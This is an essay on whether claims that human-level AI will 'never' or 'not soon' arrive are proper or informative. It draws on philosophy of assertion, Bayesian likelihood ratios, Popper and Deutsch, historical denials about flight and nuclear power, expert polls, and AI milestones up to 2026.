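Claims about the future of AI are predictions, and some philosophers think people can properly predict things they don't know. In 1994 John Williams gave the example of someone who looks at the sky and says emphatically, "It will rain soon." The speaker is firmly convinced but would not claim to know. Weiner (2005), in *Must we know what we say?*, described Captain Jack Aubrey, who has long experience of fighting the French and has watched their ships all day. At two in the afternoon he tells his lieutenant that the French will wait until nightfall to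 attack. Aubrey doesn't know this, since he has not intercepted their orders, but his statement seems proper. Weiner concluded that a proper assertion has to be true, but that the speaker need not know it. By that standard, nobody can yet tell whether a "never" about AI is proper.

Benton (2012), in *Assertion, Knowledge, and Predictions*, replied that Aubrey's case also shows the usual signs of the knowledge norm. Aubrey's statement sounds bad if he adds "but I don't know that they will", and the lieutenant can properly ask him how he knows. In Weiner's own version, Aubrey then admits that he doesn't know and retreats to "my prediction is that they will". Benton thinks the original statement seems acceptable only because everyone can see that Aubrey has to make a decision before nightfall and cannot know in time.

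That excuse seldom applies to a claim of "never". A minister deciding whether to prepare for human-level AI may urgently need a forecast for the next ten years, but very few decisions depend on a definite answer about whether it will ever arrive.

People may know that some of their predictions are true, in which case they need no excuse for asserting them. Ninan (2022), in *Assertion, Evidence, and the Future*, discusses cases where someone can properly say that a thing will happen but cannot properly say later that it has happened, although their evidence has not changed. He argues that the person knew it at first and lost the knowledge only because time passed. If he is right, the knowledge norm allows many ordinary predictions, and "not in the next year or two" might be among them.

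*Iffy predictions and proper expectations* (Benton and Turri, 2013) sets a lower standard for predicting than for asserting. A person may predict something if they properly expect it, meaning that they think it more likely than not and their evidence supports this. On Benton and Turri's scale of commitment, a guess needs no evidence and earns no credit if it turns out right. A correct prediction earns some credit, and an assertion earns full credit but requires knowledge. A guarantee requires the speaker to know that they know. Tom may say "I predict that it will never come", provided his evidence supports his 90%, but Maya may not.

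In Cariani, in *On Predicting*, the standard has three parts:

1. The evidence available in the conversation does not already settle the matter.
2. There is a serious possibility that evidence settling it will turn up.
3. The speaker properly expects the prediction to be true.

The second condition matters for "never". Cariani gives the example "A city will never be built here". If people build a city there, someone will find out that the prediction was false. If they never do, there may be no point at which anyone finds out that it was true. He thinks the prediction is still proper, because evidence against it could turn up. Similarly, events can refute a prediction that human-level AI will never be built, but they cannot confirm it while anyone is still able to build it. The prediction can therefore go unrefuted for centuries even if its author didn't know it was true.

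Cariani also relaxes the third condition. He thinks someone can properly predict that Spain will win the World Cup even if they wouldn't bet on Spain against all the other teams combined, as long as Spain is more likely to win than any other single team.

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) go further and argue that ordinary assertion needs only weak belief. In one example, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have one each. Asked who will win, a colleague can reply "It'll be Claire", although the chance is only one in four. Speakers balance accuracy against informativeness, and "somebody will win" would be safer but useless. In another example, nobody faults a game-show contestant who admits to not knowing when the Seven Years' War began, is told to guess, and says "The war started in 1760."

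Someone who says a flat "never" might then have very little confidence in it. Suppose a researcher gives each of the next five decades a 15% chance of being the one in which human-level AI arrives, and gives "never" the remaining 25%. If someone asks her which decade it will come in, "never" is her single most likely answer. But she thinks it is three times as likely to come as not, so she should answer yes if asked whether it will ever come. A newspaper that printed only "never" would misrepresent her in a way its readers could not detect.

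*Assertion and Its Many Norms* (Williams, 2017) argues that the state of mind an assertion requires depends on its purpose. Someone informing others needs knowledge, someone giving an opinion needs belief, and someone proclaiming a faith needs conviction. This fits the way people talk about AI. A textbook writer, a dinner guest and a campaigner can all say "never" for different purposes, and only the textbook writer is clearly claiming to pass on knowledge.

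Applied to the two forecasters, and assuming that their evidence supports their numbers, the accounts give different results:

| Account | May Tom say "never"? | May Maya say "never"? | May either say "not within 20 years"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge norm | Only if he knows it | No | Only if they know it |
| Truth norm | Only if it never comes | No, her evidence is against it | Only if it does not come by then |
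| Proper expectation, for predictions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weak assertion | Yes | Not in answer to "Will it ever come?" | Yes |

A flat "never" would be most significant under the knowledge norm, because a listener could at least hold the speaker to that standard. But speakers often fall short of the norms they accept, and weaker accounts of assertion don't require knowledge. The natural response to a "never" is therefore to ask how the speaker knows.

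### What a "never" is worth as evidence

A statement can be useful evidence even if the speaker does not know it is true. Its value depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the speaker is to make the statement if a barrier exists than if none does. If 60% of people with a certain training would say "never" in a world with a barrier, and 30% would say it in a world without one, the ratio is 2.

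To update, a listener multiplies the odds by this ratio. A 10% chance of a barrier is odds of 1 to 9, and a ratio of 2 makes them 2 to 9, or about 18%. The numbers here are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often people say "never" in worlds with and without barriers:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a barrier | Chance of a barrier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
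| One person's "never" | 2 | 2 to 9 | About 18% |
| "Never" from two people who judged independently | 4 | 4 to 9 | About 31% |
| An argument that others can check and have not faulted | 20 | 20 to 9 | About 69% |

A checkable argument has a higher ratio than a bare opinion, which gives experts no reasoning to check. If the argument's conclusion is false, the argument usually contains a mistake that someone can find, so an argument for a barrier that doesn't exist will rarely survive expert scrutiny.

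Nobody can know of a barrier that does not exist, so in the second row of the table, the chance that the speaker knows of one is at most 18%. It is lower if some people who say "never" are relying on a hunch. A listener who starts from these odds should conclude that the speaker probably does not know that their claim is true.

More speakers add much evidence only if they formed their opinions independently. Ten independent opinions, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the odds about a thousandfold and make a barrier nearly certain. If all ten people took the idea from the same book, they provide little more evidence than its author did.

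The speaker's field also matters. An experienced machine-learning researcher's "not soon" can be much better evidence than their "never", because they know a great deal about present methods and how fast those methods improve. To justify "never", they would need to show that there is a barrier to every method, and the grounds for that would have to come from a more general subject, such as physics or the mathematics of computation.

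The published impossibility arguments about brains, Gödel's theorem and learning time can be checked, and critics have found serious gaps in each. A listener who agrees with the critics should give those arguments a ratio far below 20. If capable people have looked for a barrier for decades and produced only faulty arguments, their failure may be slight evidence that no barrier exists.

This arithmetic doesn't apply to a speaker who says "never" because they expect people to refuse to build human-level AI. They are making a forecast about laws and motives, so their statement isn't evidence of a technical barrier.

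### Does the hedge show more knowledge or less?

The case for "not soon, if ever" is that it separates the question of whether human-level AI will come soon, on which there is evidence, from the question of whether it will ever come, on which there is very little. Researchers can study the weaknesses of present systems and the pace of improvement, but not the methods of the year 2300. A speaker who claims only what the evidence supports seems to understand the subject better than one who claims more.

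Such a speaker may also be better calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if things they call 90% likely happen about 90% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. People who often say "never" or "certainly" meet this standard only if they are right nearly every time they use those words.

The argument against treating "not soon, if ever" as a sign of knowledge is that the claim is hard to prove wrong. No event can refute "if ever", and "not soon" is almost as hard to refute without a date. On Benton and Turri's scale, speakers get less credit for weaker commitments. Someone who has never read anything about AI can say "not soon, if ever" about it, or about fusion power or a cure for ageing, and will often be right because most ambitious technologies don't arrive in any given few years.

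Somebody could be right to doubt most predicted breakthroughs and still have no idea which of them is about to happen. Good calibration does not rule this out. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell the wet days from the dry ones in advance.

Both sides have a point. "Not soon, if ever" is more likely than "never" to stay within what the speaker knows, but because it is easier to justify, it is weaker evidence that they know much. A speaker can strengthen that evidence by giving a date, a probability and an observation that would change their mind. Bouchard did this by giving a date and a probability, and by stating that language models had never produced a correct new idea. That statement soon went out of date, which gave readers a reason to trust the forecast less. Ord gave detailed reasons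 for his wide range of three to more than a hundred years, so it probably reflects more knowledge than many confident dates do, even though it looks much vaguer.

Saying "not soon, if ever" is fairly reliable evidence that the speaker knows of no barrier that makes human-level AI impossible. Benton and Turri suggest that people who make a claim should make the strongest one their evidence permits. A sceptic who had a proof that human-level AI was impossible would therefore have no reason to make the weaker claim, just as a mathematician who had proved that an equation has no solution would not say that nobody is likely to solve it this year. The evidence is not conclusive, because Cariani points out that people often hold back in less cooperative settings, such as a courtroom, and an academic who believed in a barrier might hedge to avoid ridicule.

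### When "nobody knows how" is a good reason

Sceptics often support their forecasts by saying that nobody knows how to build human-level AI. To conclude from this alone that nobody can build it is an argument from ignorance, which treats the lack of evidence for a claim as proof that the claim is false. Failing to find something can still be good evidence that it isn't there, depending on how likely the search was to find it if it was. A person who looks round a living room and sees no elephant can conclude that there is none, but can't rule out a flea in the same way.

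The same applies to a search for a method. Suppose the chance of a barrier again starts at 10%. If researchers would have had only a 5% chance of building human-level AI by now without a barrier, their failure raises the chance of a barrier to about 10.5%. If they would have had a 90% chance, it raises it to about 53%. It is hard to decide which figure is closer to the truth. Researchers have worked on AI for some seventy years, but for most of that time they had very weak computers and few colleagues, so the early decades of failure should count for much less than recent ones.

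"Nobody knows how" is a better reason for "not soon". A project that needs a new idea takes time, because somebody must have the idea, test it and build something with it. A sceptic has evidence about the near future if they can name the missing ability and show that it has improved slowly. Ord's remark that inefficient learning has hardly improved is evidence of this kind. The sceptic must also show that the ability is necessary, because Ord's remark would be irrelevant if a system could do people's work without learning efficiently.

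An outsider who says "nobody" has a method can know only that nobody has published one. AI companies keep their best models and much of their research secret, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. An outsider's ignorance of a method is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it would be in a field where researchers publish everything promptly.

Believers can make the same mistake in reverse by arguing that human-level AI must be possible because nobody has proved it impossible. The lack of a proof supports their view only to the extent that somebody would probably have found one if a barrier existed.

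### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. He reasoned that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that people cannot work out today what they will discover only tomorrow. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with the wheel. Anyone in the Stone Age who predicted its invention in detail would have had to explain what a wheel was, and so would have invented it.

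Anyone who says "never" because they think nobody will find a method would have to survey ideas that don't exist yet and judge that none of them will work. Someone who is certain that a missing idea will turn up faces an equally serious difficulty, since they can't inspect that idea either.

Popper's argument excludes predicting what an idea will be, but people can often predict that somebody will have one. A company that employs a thousand good engineers can expect useful inventions next year without being able to describe them. People can also rule some inventions out in advance. Physicists don't need to examine every future design for a perpetual motion machine, because the laws of thermodynamics exclude them all. Popper's objection therefore applies to a "never" that rests on the failure of known methods, but not to one that rests on a law of nature. It also hardly applies if human-level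 AI needs only more computing power and better versions of present methods.

### Deutsch on what the laws of nature permit

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that any physical transformation is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. If a transformation remained out of reach no matter what people knew, he reasons, that regularity would have an explanation, and the explanation would itself be a law of nature. By this standard, anyone who says that human-level AI can never be built has to identify a law that forbids it.

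No known law of nature rules out human-level AI. Brains are physical objects, so the laws of nature evidently allow at least one kind of matter to do people's intellectual work. Deutsch argues that a general-purpose computer can in principle simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory, and he has concluded that artificial general intelligence must be possible, but not that it was close. In a 2012 essay he wrote that the field had made no progress towards it in six decades.

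The argument depends heavily on the condition "given the right knowledge". Sufficient knowledge might be so hard to find that no search succeeds before the stars burn out. Bostrom, too, allows for technologies that are physically possible but out of reach. Deutsch could answer that limits on time and resources are part of what defines a transformation, so the laws of physics might forbid building human-level AI within a million years without forbidding it altogether. But then someone who says "never" could appeal to such a limit without naming any new law. They would still have to show that the search is that hard, and the existence of brains does not settle this, because evolution may have been very lucky.

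So Deutsch's argument is a good reason to reject an unexplained claim that human-level AI is impossible, but a weaker reason to reject the claim that it will never be built, because people may fail to find a way to build it or decide not to look for one.

### The same standard for "inevitable"

"Inevitable" is a stronger claim than "it will come one day". The equivalent sceptical claim is "impossible", and "inevitable" needs at least as much support. Someone who calls human-level AI unconditionally inevitable has to know that some method exists, that people will find it, and that nothing will stop them from looking for it or using it. To be 99% sure of all three, they have to be about 99.7% sure of each, if the three are independent. Someone who calls it inevitable only if research continues still has to be nearly certain that a method exists and that people will find and use it.

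The conversational tests give the same results as before. "It is inevitable, but I don't know that it will happen" is absurd, so a speaker who calls it inevitable presents themselves as knowing that it will happen. The statement's strength as evidence again depends on its likelihood ratio. If 80% of AI executives would call AGI inevitable whether or not it was, because investors like to hear it, the ratio is 1 and a listener learns nothing. A sceptic's "never" is likewise weaker evidence if they have built a career on saying it.

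Popper's objection applies to a believer who relies on an undiscovered idea. Deutsch's principle helps that believer less than it may seem to, because something achievable is not certain to be achieved. A believer who relies on measured progress with known methods is in a better position, but has to show that those methods lead all the way to human level and that people will keep using them.

Building a single human-level system would refute "never", but no number of years without one could strictly refute "it will come one day". Even the arrival of human-level AI would not prove that it had been inevitable, because people also build things they could have chosen not to build.

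## How past claims of "never" and "not soon" turned out

Many people distrust any "never" about technology because some famous ones have failed. According to Clarke's first law, which the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1962, a distinguished but elderly scientist who says that something is possible is almost certainly right, but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong." If the law held for AI, such a scientist's "never" would be a sign that human-level AI was coming. People usually support the law with stories about flight and nuclear energy, but most of the scientists in those stories said something narrower than "impossible".

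### Flight

The usual first example is Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer. Collections of foolish predictions quote him as saying in 1902 that heavier-than-air flight was "unpractical and insignificant, if not utterly impossible". Today in Science History's *Simon Newcomb Quotes* points out that nobody who repeats this line gives a source.

Newcomb's published articles were more careful. In *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), Newcomb argued that carrying even one person would require "some new metal or some new force". He reasoned that doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so a design that can carry a button may fail when enlarged to carry a man. He went further in his chapter on flying machines in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields* (1906), parts of which had appeared in a magazine in October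 1903. There he considered it as certain as any physical fact that no combination of known substances, machinery and forces would let people fly long distances. He also thought that people might discover new forces in the twentieth century that would carry them between continents faster than birds.

Newcomb meant "not by any known means", and he was wrong even about that, because eight weeks after the magazine article the Wright brothers flew with wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. His arithmetic was correct, but it applied only to machines of the same shape, and he admitted that Alexander Graham Bell had shown how a different design could get round it. He also understood that a faster wing can carry more weight, but he couldn't see how anyone would land at that speed.

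Wilbur Wright knew far more about wings than Newcomb did, and he also got the date wrong. After disappointing glider trials in 1901, he predicted that people would fly some day, but not in his or his brother Orville's lifetime. According to *Not within a Thousand Years*, Orville later remembered the remark as "Not within a thousand years would man ever fly!" In a 1908 speech, quoted in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur gave the figure as fifty years. Both of Wilbur's own versions amount to "not soon", and the brothers proved him wrong about two years after the trials.

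Wilbur Wright told his audience in 1908 that the shock had made him refrain from all prediction ever since. But in January of that year, he had predicted in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem independently. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel eighteen months after that prediction, although how independent the European designers were of the Wrights is debatable.

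### Nuclear energy

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk in Leicester about changing one element into another. The Times, as quoted in *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported that he said anyone who looked for a source of power in this process "was talking moonshine". Nature's account, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), also has the word "moonshine" and no qualification. But *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) gives a version that limits the remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and present knowledge.

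The qualification fits Rutherford's main subject, the use of machines to fire protons at nuclei. Only about one proton in 100 million split a lithium nucleus, and each split released 17 million electronvolts. Even if each proton carried only 20,000 electronvolts, the machine would have used more than 100,000 times as much energy as it released. Rutherford was therefore claiming that this particular method would not be a source of energy, and he was right.

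He was less dismissive of neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. Neutrons have no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them. In a 1936 lecture Rutherford said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if somebody could find a way to produce enough of them using little energy. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford had privately foreseen nuclear weapons and played down atomic energy to delay them. If Jenkin is right, the "moonshine" remark is poor evidence of what Rutherford believed.

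Other physicists made broader denials. Robert Millikan, the head of the California Institute of Technology, thought that the creator had made nature foolproof and that people were "powerless to do any titanic physical damage". This was close to a claim of "never", and the atomic bomb disproved it in 1945. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes Rutherford, Einstein and Bohr as doubting that particle bombardment would provide useful power "anytime in the near future". Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical use of nuclear energy seemed. Within three years, chemists in Berlin had found that neutrons split uranium.

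People who expected nuclear energy to be harnessed were not much better at predicting when. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected in 1924 that scientists would eventually release it, but only after people had travelled to the Moon. The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky wrote in 1922 that this would "inevitably happen", perhaps soon or perhaps in a century.

In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted to know whether Enrico Fermi took the idea of a nuclear chain reaction seriously. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* retells how Fermi first replied "Nuts!" When Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, Fermi said he meant that it was a remote possibility, and then put the probability at 10%. Rabi objected that 10% was not remote if people might die of it. Fermi had given a low probability, which a single success cannot refute. He then worked on the experiments that could settle the matter,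 and in December 1942 his team ran the first controlled chain reaction.

### Denials that held

Scientists have also made claims of "never" that nobody has overturned. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) treats the law of conservation of energy as a prediction that no perpetual motion machine will ever work. Inventors have tested that prediction many times, and it has always held. Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can solve the halting problem still stands after ninety years, and more computing power cannot change that.

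Newcomb compared flight to squaring the circle, or constructing a square with the same area as a given circle. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann completed the proof that this is impossible with a straightedge and compass. The restriction to those tools matters, because dividing every angle into three equal parts is also impossible with them but possible with a ruler that has two marks on it. Turing's theorem is limited too, since a program can still determine whether many particular programs will stop. Even these denials are safe only because they specify exactly which methods they exclude.

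Some claims of "never" were correct before anyone could prove them. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine attempts to square the circle or build perpetual motion machines. Lindemann proved that squaring the circle was impossible more than a century later, and physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s. The academy relied largely on a long record of failure and turned out to be right. Newcomb relied partly on a similar record, but birds already showed that something heavier than air could fly.

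### Why the failures are famous

Newcomb himself described a denial that proved correct. Late in the nineteenth century, Congress paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. People ridiculed the scientists who called the plan absurd, but the scientists were right that it wouldn't work. Hardly anyone quotes them today, because a correct denial isn't followed by a dramatic event that makes people remember it.

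This selection effect can be very strong. Suppose scientists make 1,000 claims that something is impossible, and 50 of the claims turn out to be wrong. If people still quote 20 of the wrong claims but only 5 of the 950 correct ones, then 80% of the famous claims are wrong, compared with 5% of all the claims. A reader of a book of bad predictions could then find Clarke's law obviously true even though it was false.

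Retelling makes the bias worse by turning cautious claims into absolute ones, and the stronger versions still appear in arguments about AI. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, which warns readers not to trust confident sceptics, repeats the thousand-year version of Wilbur's prediction. It also cites a 1903 New York Times article that put a working flying machine one million to ten million years away. That article was dismissive, but its figure came from a sarcastic comparison with the evolution of birds.

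### Forecasts that came too early

According to Clarke's law, scientists who say that something is possible are more likely to be right than those who say it is impossible, but they can still be badly wrong about when it will happen. Wright noted in 1908 that two years had passed since three aviation pioneers in France predicted that somebody there would surpass the Wrights within three months. In 1900 an American chemist wondered whether radium would soon light bicycle lamps. In the 1950s Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, often said that nuclear electricity would be too cheap to meter.

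AI researchers have made many optimistic forecasts. The researchers who proposed the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave the field its name, wanted machines to use language, form abstractions and improve themselves. They expected ten people to make a significant advance on at least one of these problems in two months. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have looked like the most reliable forecast available, because the organisers were the leading experts and some had built working computers. One had designed the IBM 701, which had about nine kilobytes of memory. In 1965 Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Good was even more optimistic, guessing 1978.

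Overly optimistic predictions about AI continued after the early years. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still recruiting radiologists in 2021.

Armstrong and colleagues analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third of them, among experts and non-experts alike, put it 15 to 25 years away. The predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern as those whose dates had not yet arrived. Experts also disagreed with one another about as much as non-experts did. When dates after 2100 were excluded, the standard deviation of the predictions was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

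Armstrong and colleagues also checked the predictions for 2009 that Kurzweil published in 1999. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements, and a prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% was impressive for such specific claims. In one of the reviews that Kurzweil commissioned himself, however, he scored 102 out of 108.

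### Dreyfus

The best-known sceptic of early AI was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. In his 1965 paper *Alchemy and AI*, he predicted that the field's optimism would fade, as it had after earlier successes, and that computers would struggle with ambiguous language. He argued that people rely on context and unconscious processes that programs lacked. Armstrong and colleagues consider these judgements astonishingly prescient, especially from someone with no background in computing.

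Dreyfus went too far in suggesting that computers might be near their limit. He wrote that nothing could be done at the time to work directly towards intelligent machines, and that in the long run people should think about non-digital machines. He was also too pessimistic about computer chess, and in 1967 he lost to the program Mac Hack. He was right that intelligent machines would not come soon or from the methods of the time, but digital computers can now handle ambiguous language very well.

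Armstrong and colleagues think a reasonable person in 1965 would have trusted the experts over Dreyfus and been wrong. They recommend that everyone be less certain. They don't conclude that outsiders deserve more trust, since most outsiders' predictions are bad too.

### Polls that offered "never"

Researchers returned to Dartmouth in July 2006 for the AI@50 conference, where attendees were polled on the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of people interested in AI when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents were told to assume that science continued without major disruption, and to give the years by which such machines would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. They could also answer "never".

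| Poll | Respondents | Question | "Never" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI@50 | 123 | When will machines simulate every aspect of human intelligence? | 50 (41%) |
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 | When will the chance reach 10%? | 2 (1.2%) |
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 | When will the chance reach 50%? | 7 (4.1%) |
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 | When will the chance reach 90%? | 28 (16.5%) |

Only the seven people who answered "never" for 50% thought human-level AI would probably not arrive. The 28 in the last row who answered "never" for 90% were not all predicting that it would never come, because someone who gives it an 80% chance of ever arriving should also answer "never" to that question.

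The drop from 41% to 4% does not show that experts changed their minds in seven years. "Every aspect of human intelligence" is a much higher standard than most professions, and some people may have thought it included consciousness. The samples were also very different. Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people, and fewer than a third replied. Of the 170 respondents, 72 had attended conferences on AGI, which probably attract believers in AGI.

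So far, the only AI@50 answers that have clearly proved wrong are those that predicted an early date. Six people said machines would reach this standard within ten years, but machines had not done so by 2016.

### Claims that 2025 and 2026 overtook

Recent claims about what AI would not do soon have often quickly proved wrong. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. Events that well-calibrated forecasters rate at 2.3% should happen about once in 43 cases, so this could have been bad luck, but it fits a wider pattern of underestimating AI in mathematics.

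When Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A prediction based on the first score that AI would be unable to solve such problems for many years would have been wrong within fourteen months.

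In 2014 Armstrong and colleagues used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to explain why it is so hard to predict when some achievements will happen. They distinguished goals that people can reach with hard work and resources from those that need a new idea. Progress towards the first kind is fairly predictable, but they asked how anyone could predict when somebody would prove the Riemann hypothesis. An AI-aided proof settled it in November 2026. This supports their view that nobody can reliably predict when a new idea will come, and that uncertainty applies as much to "not for decades" as to "within five years".

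Some denials were out of date when they appeared. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that scientists had no hard evidence that AI could do some of the brain's simpler tasks, "like recognizing irony". Models could already identify irony in text by late 2024.

Sceptics who doubted AI's reliability have done better. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026, consists of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try. When the models had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 86%. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Anyone who predicted in 2020 that AI would still make elementary mistakes about pictures in 2026 was right.

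Longer-range claims remain open. In his 2012 Scientific American column "In the Year 9595", Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, wrote that AI was centuries away from matching human intelligence. Nothing has yet refuted this under a strict definition of human-level AI, but it looks much less plausible than it did.

### A base rate for human-level AI?

Famous failed predictions can't show how often claims of "never" or "not soon" are wrong, because nobody has counted the ones that proved right. The 95 forecasts that Armstrong and colleagues studied are a better sample because they came from a broad search of the literature, but all of them gave a date for AI's arrival. They show that such dates are unreliable, but they can't show how often "never" is wrong.

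The record also depends on which claims count as similar. Denials that follow from a well-tested law or a theorem have an excellent record, while those based on the failure of known methods have a mixed one, since the Paris Academy was right and Newcomb was wrong about flight. For a "never" about human-level AI with no law or theorem behind it, flight is probably the closer comparison, because brains already do what the machine is supposed to do, just as birds could already fly. But one close comparison isn't enough to estimate how often such claims turn out to be wrong.

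On a strict definition, human-level AI has not arrived in any of the seven decades since 1956. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record. This gives a rough estimate of 1/9, or about 11%, for the chance that human-level AI arrives in the next decade, so someone who knew nothing else about AI could reasonably say "not soon".

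But the same rule would have misled Wilbur Wright. If he had counted the four centuries since Leonardo da Vinci designed flying machines as forty failed decades, he would have put the chance of flight in the next decade at about 2%. That estimate would have left out how much gliders had recently improved, just as the 11% figure for AI leaves out everything researchers have measured about the current pace of progress.

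Even this kind of estimate is impossible for "never", because all claims that human-level AI will never arrive depend on the same event. If it arrives in 2035, the fifty people who said "never" at AI@50 will all be proved wrong at once. Until then, their predictions amount to one unresolved case and can't be counted as successes.
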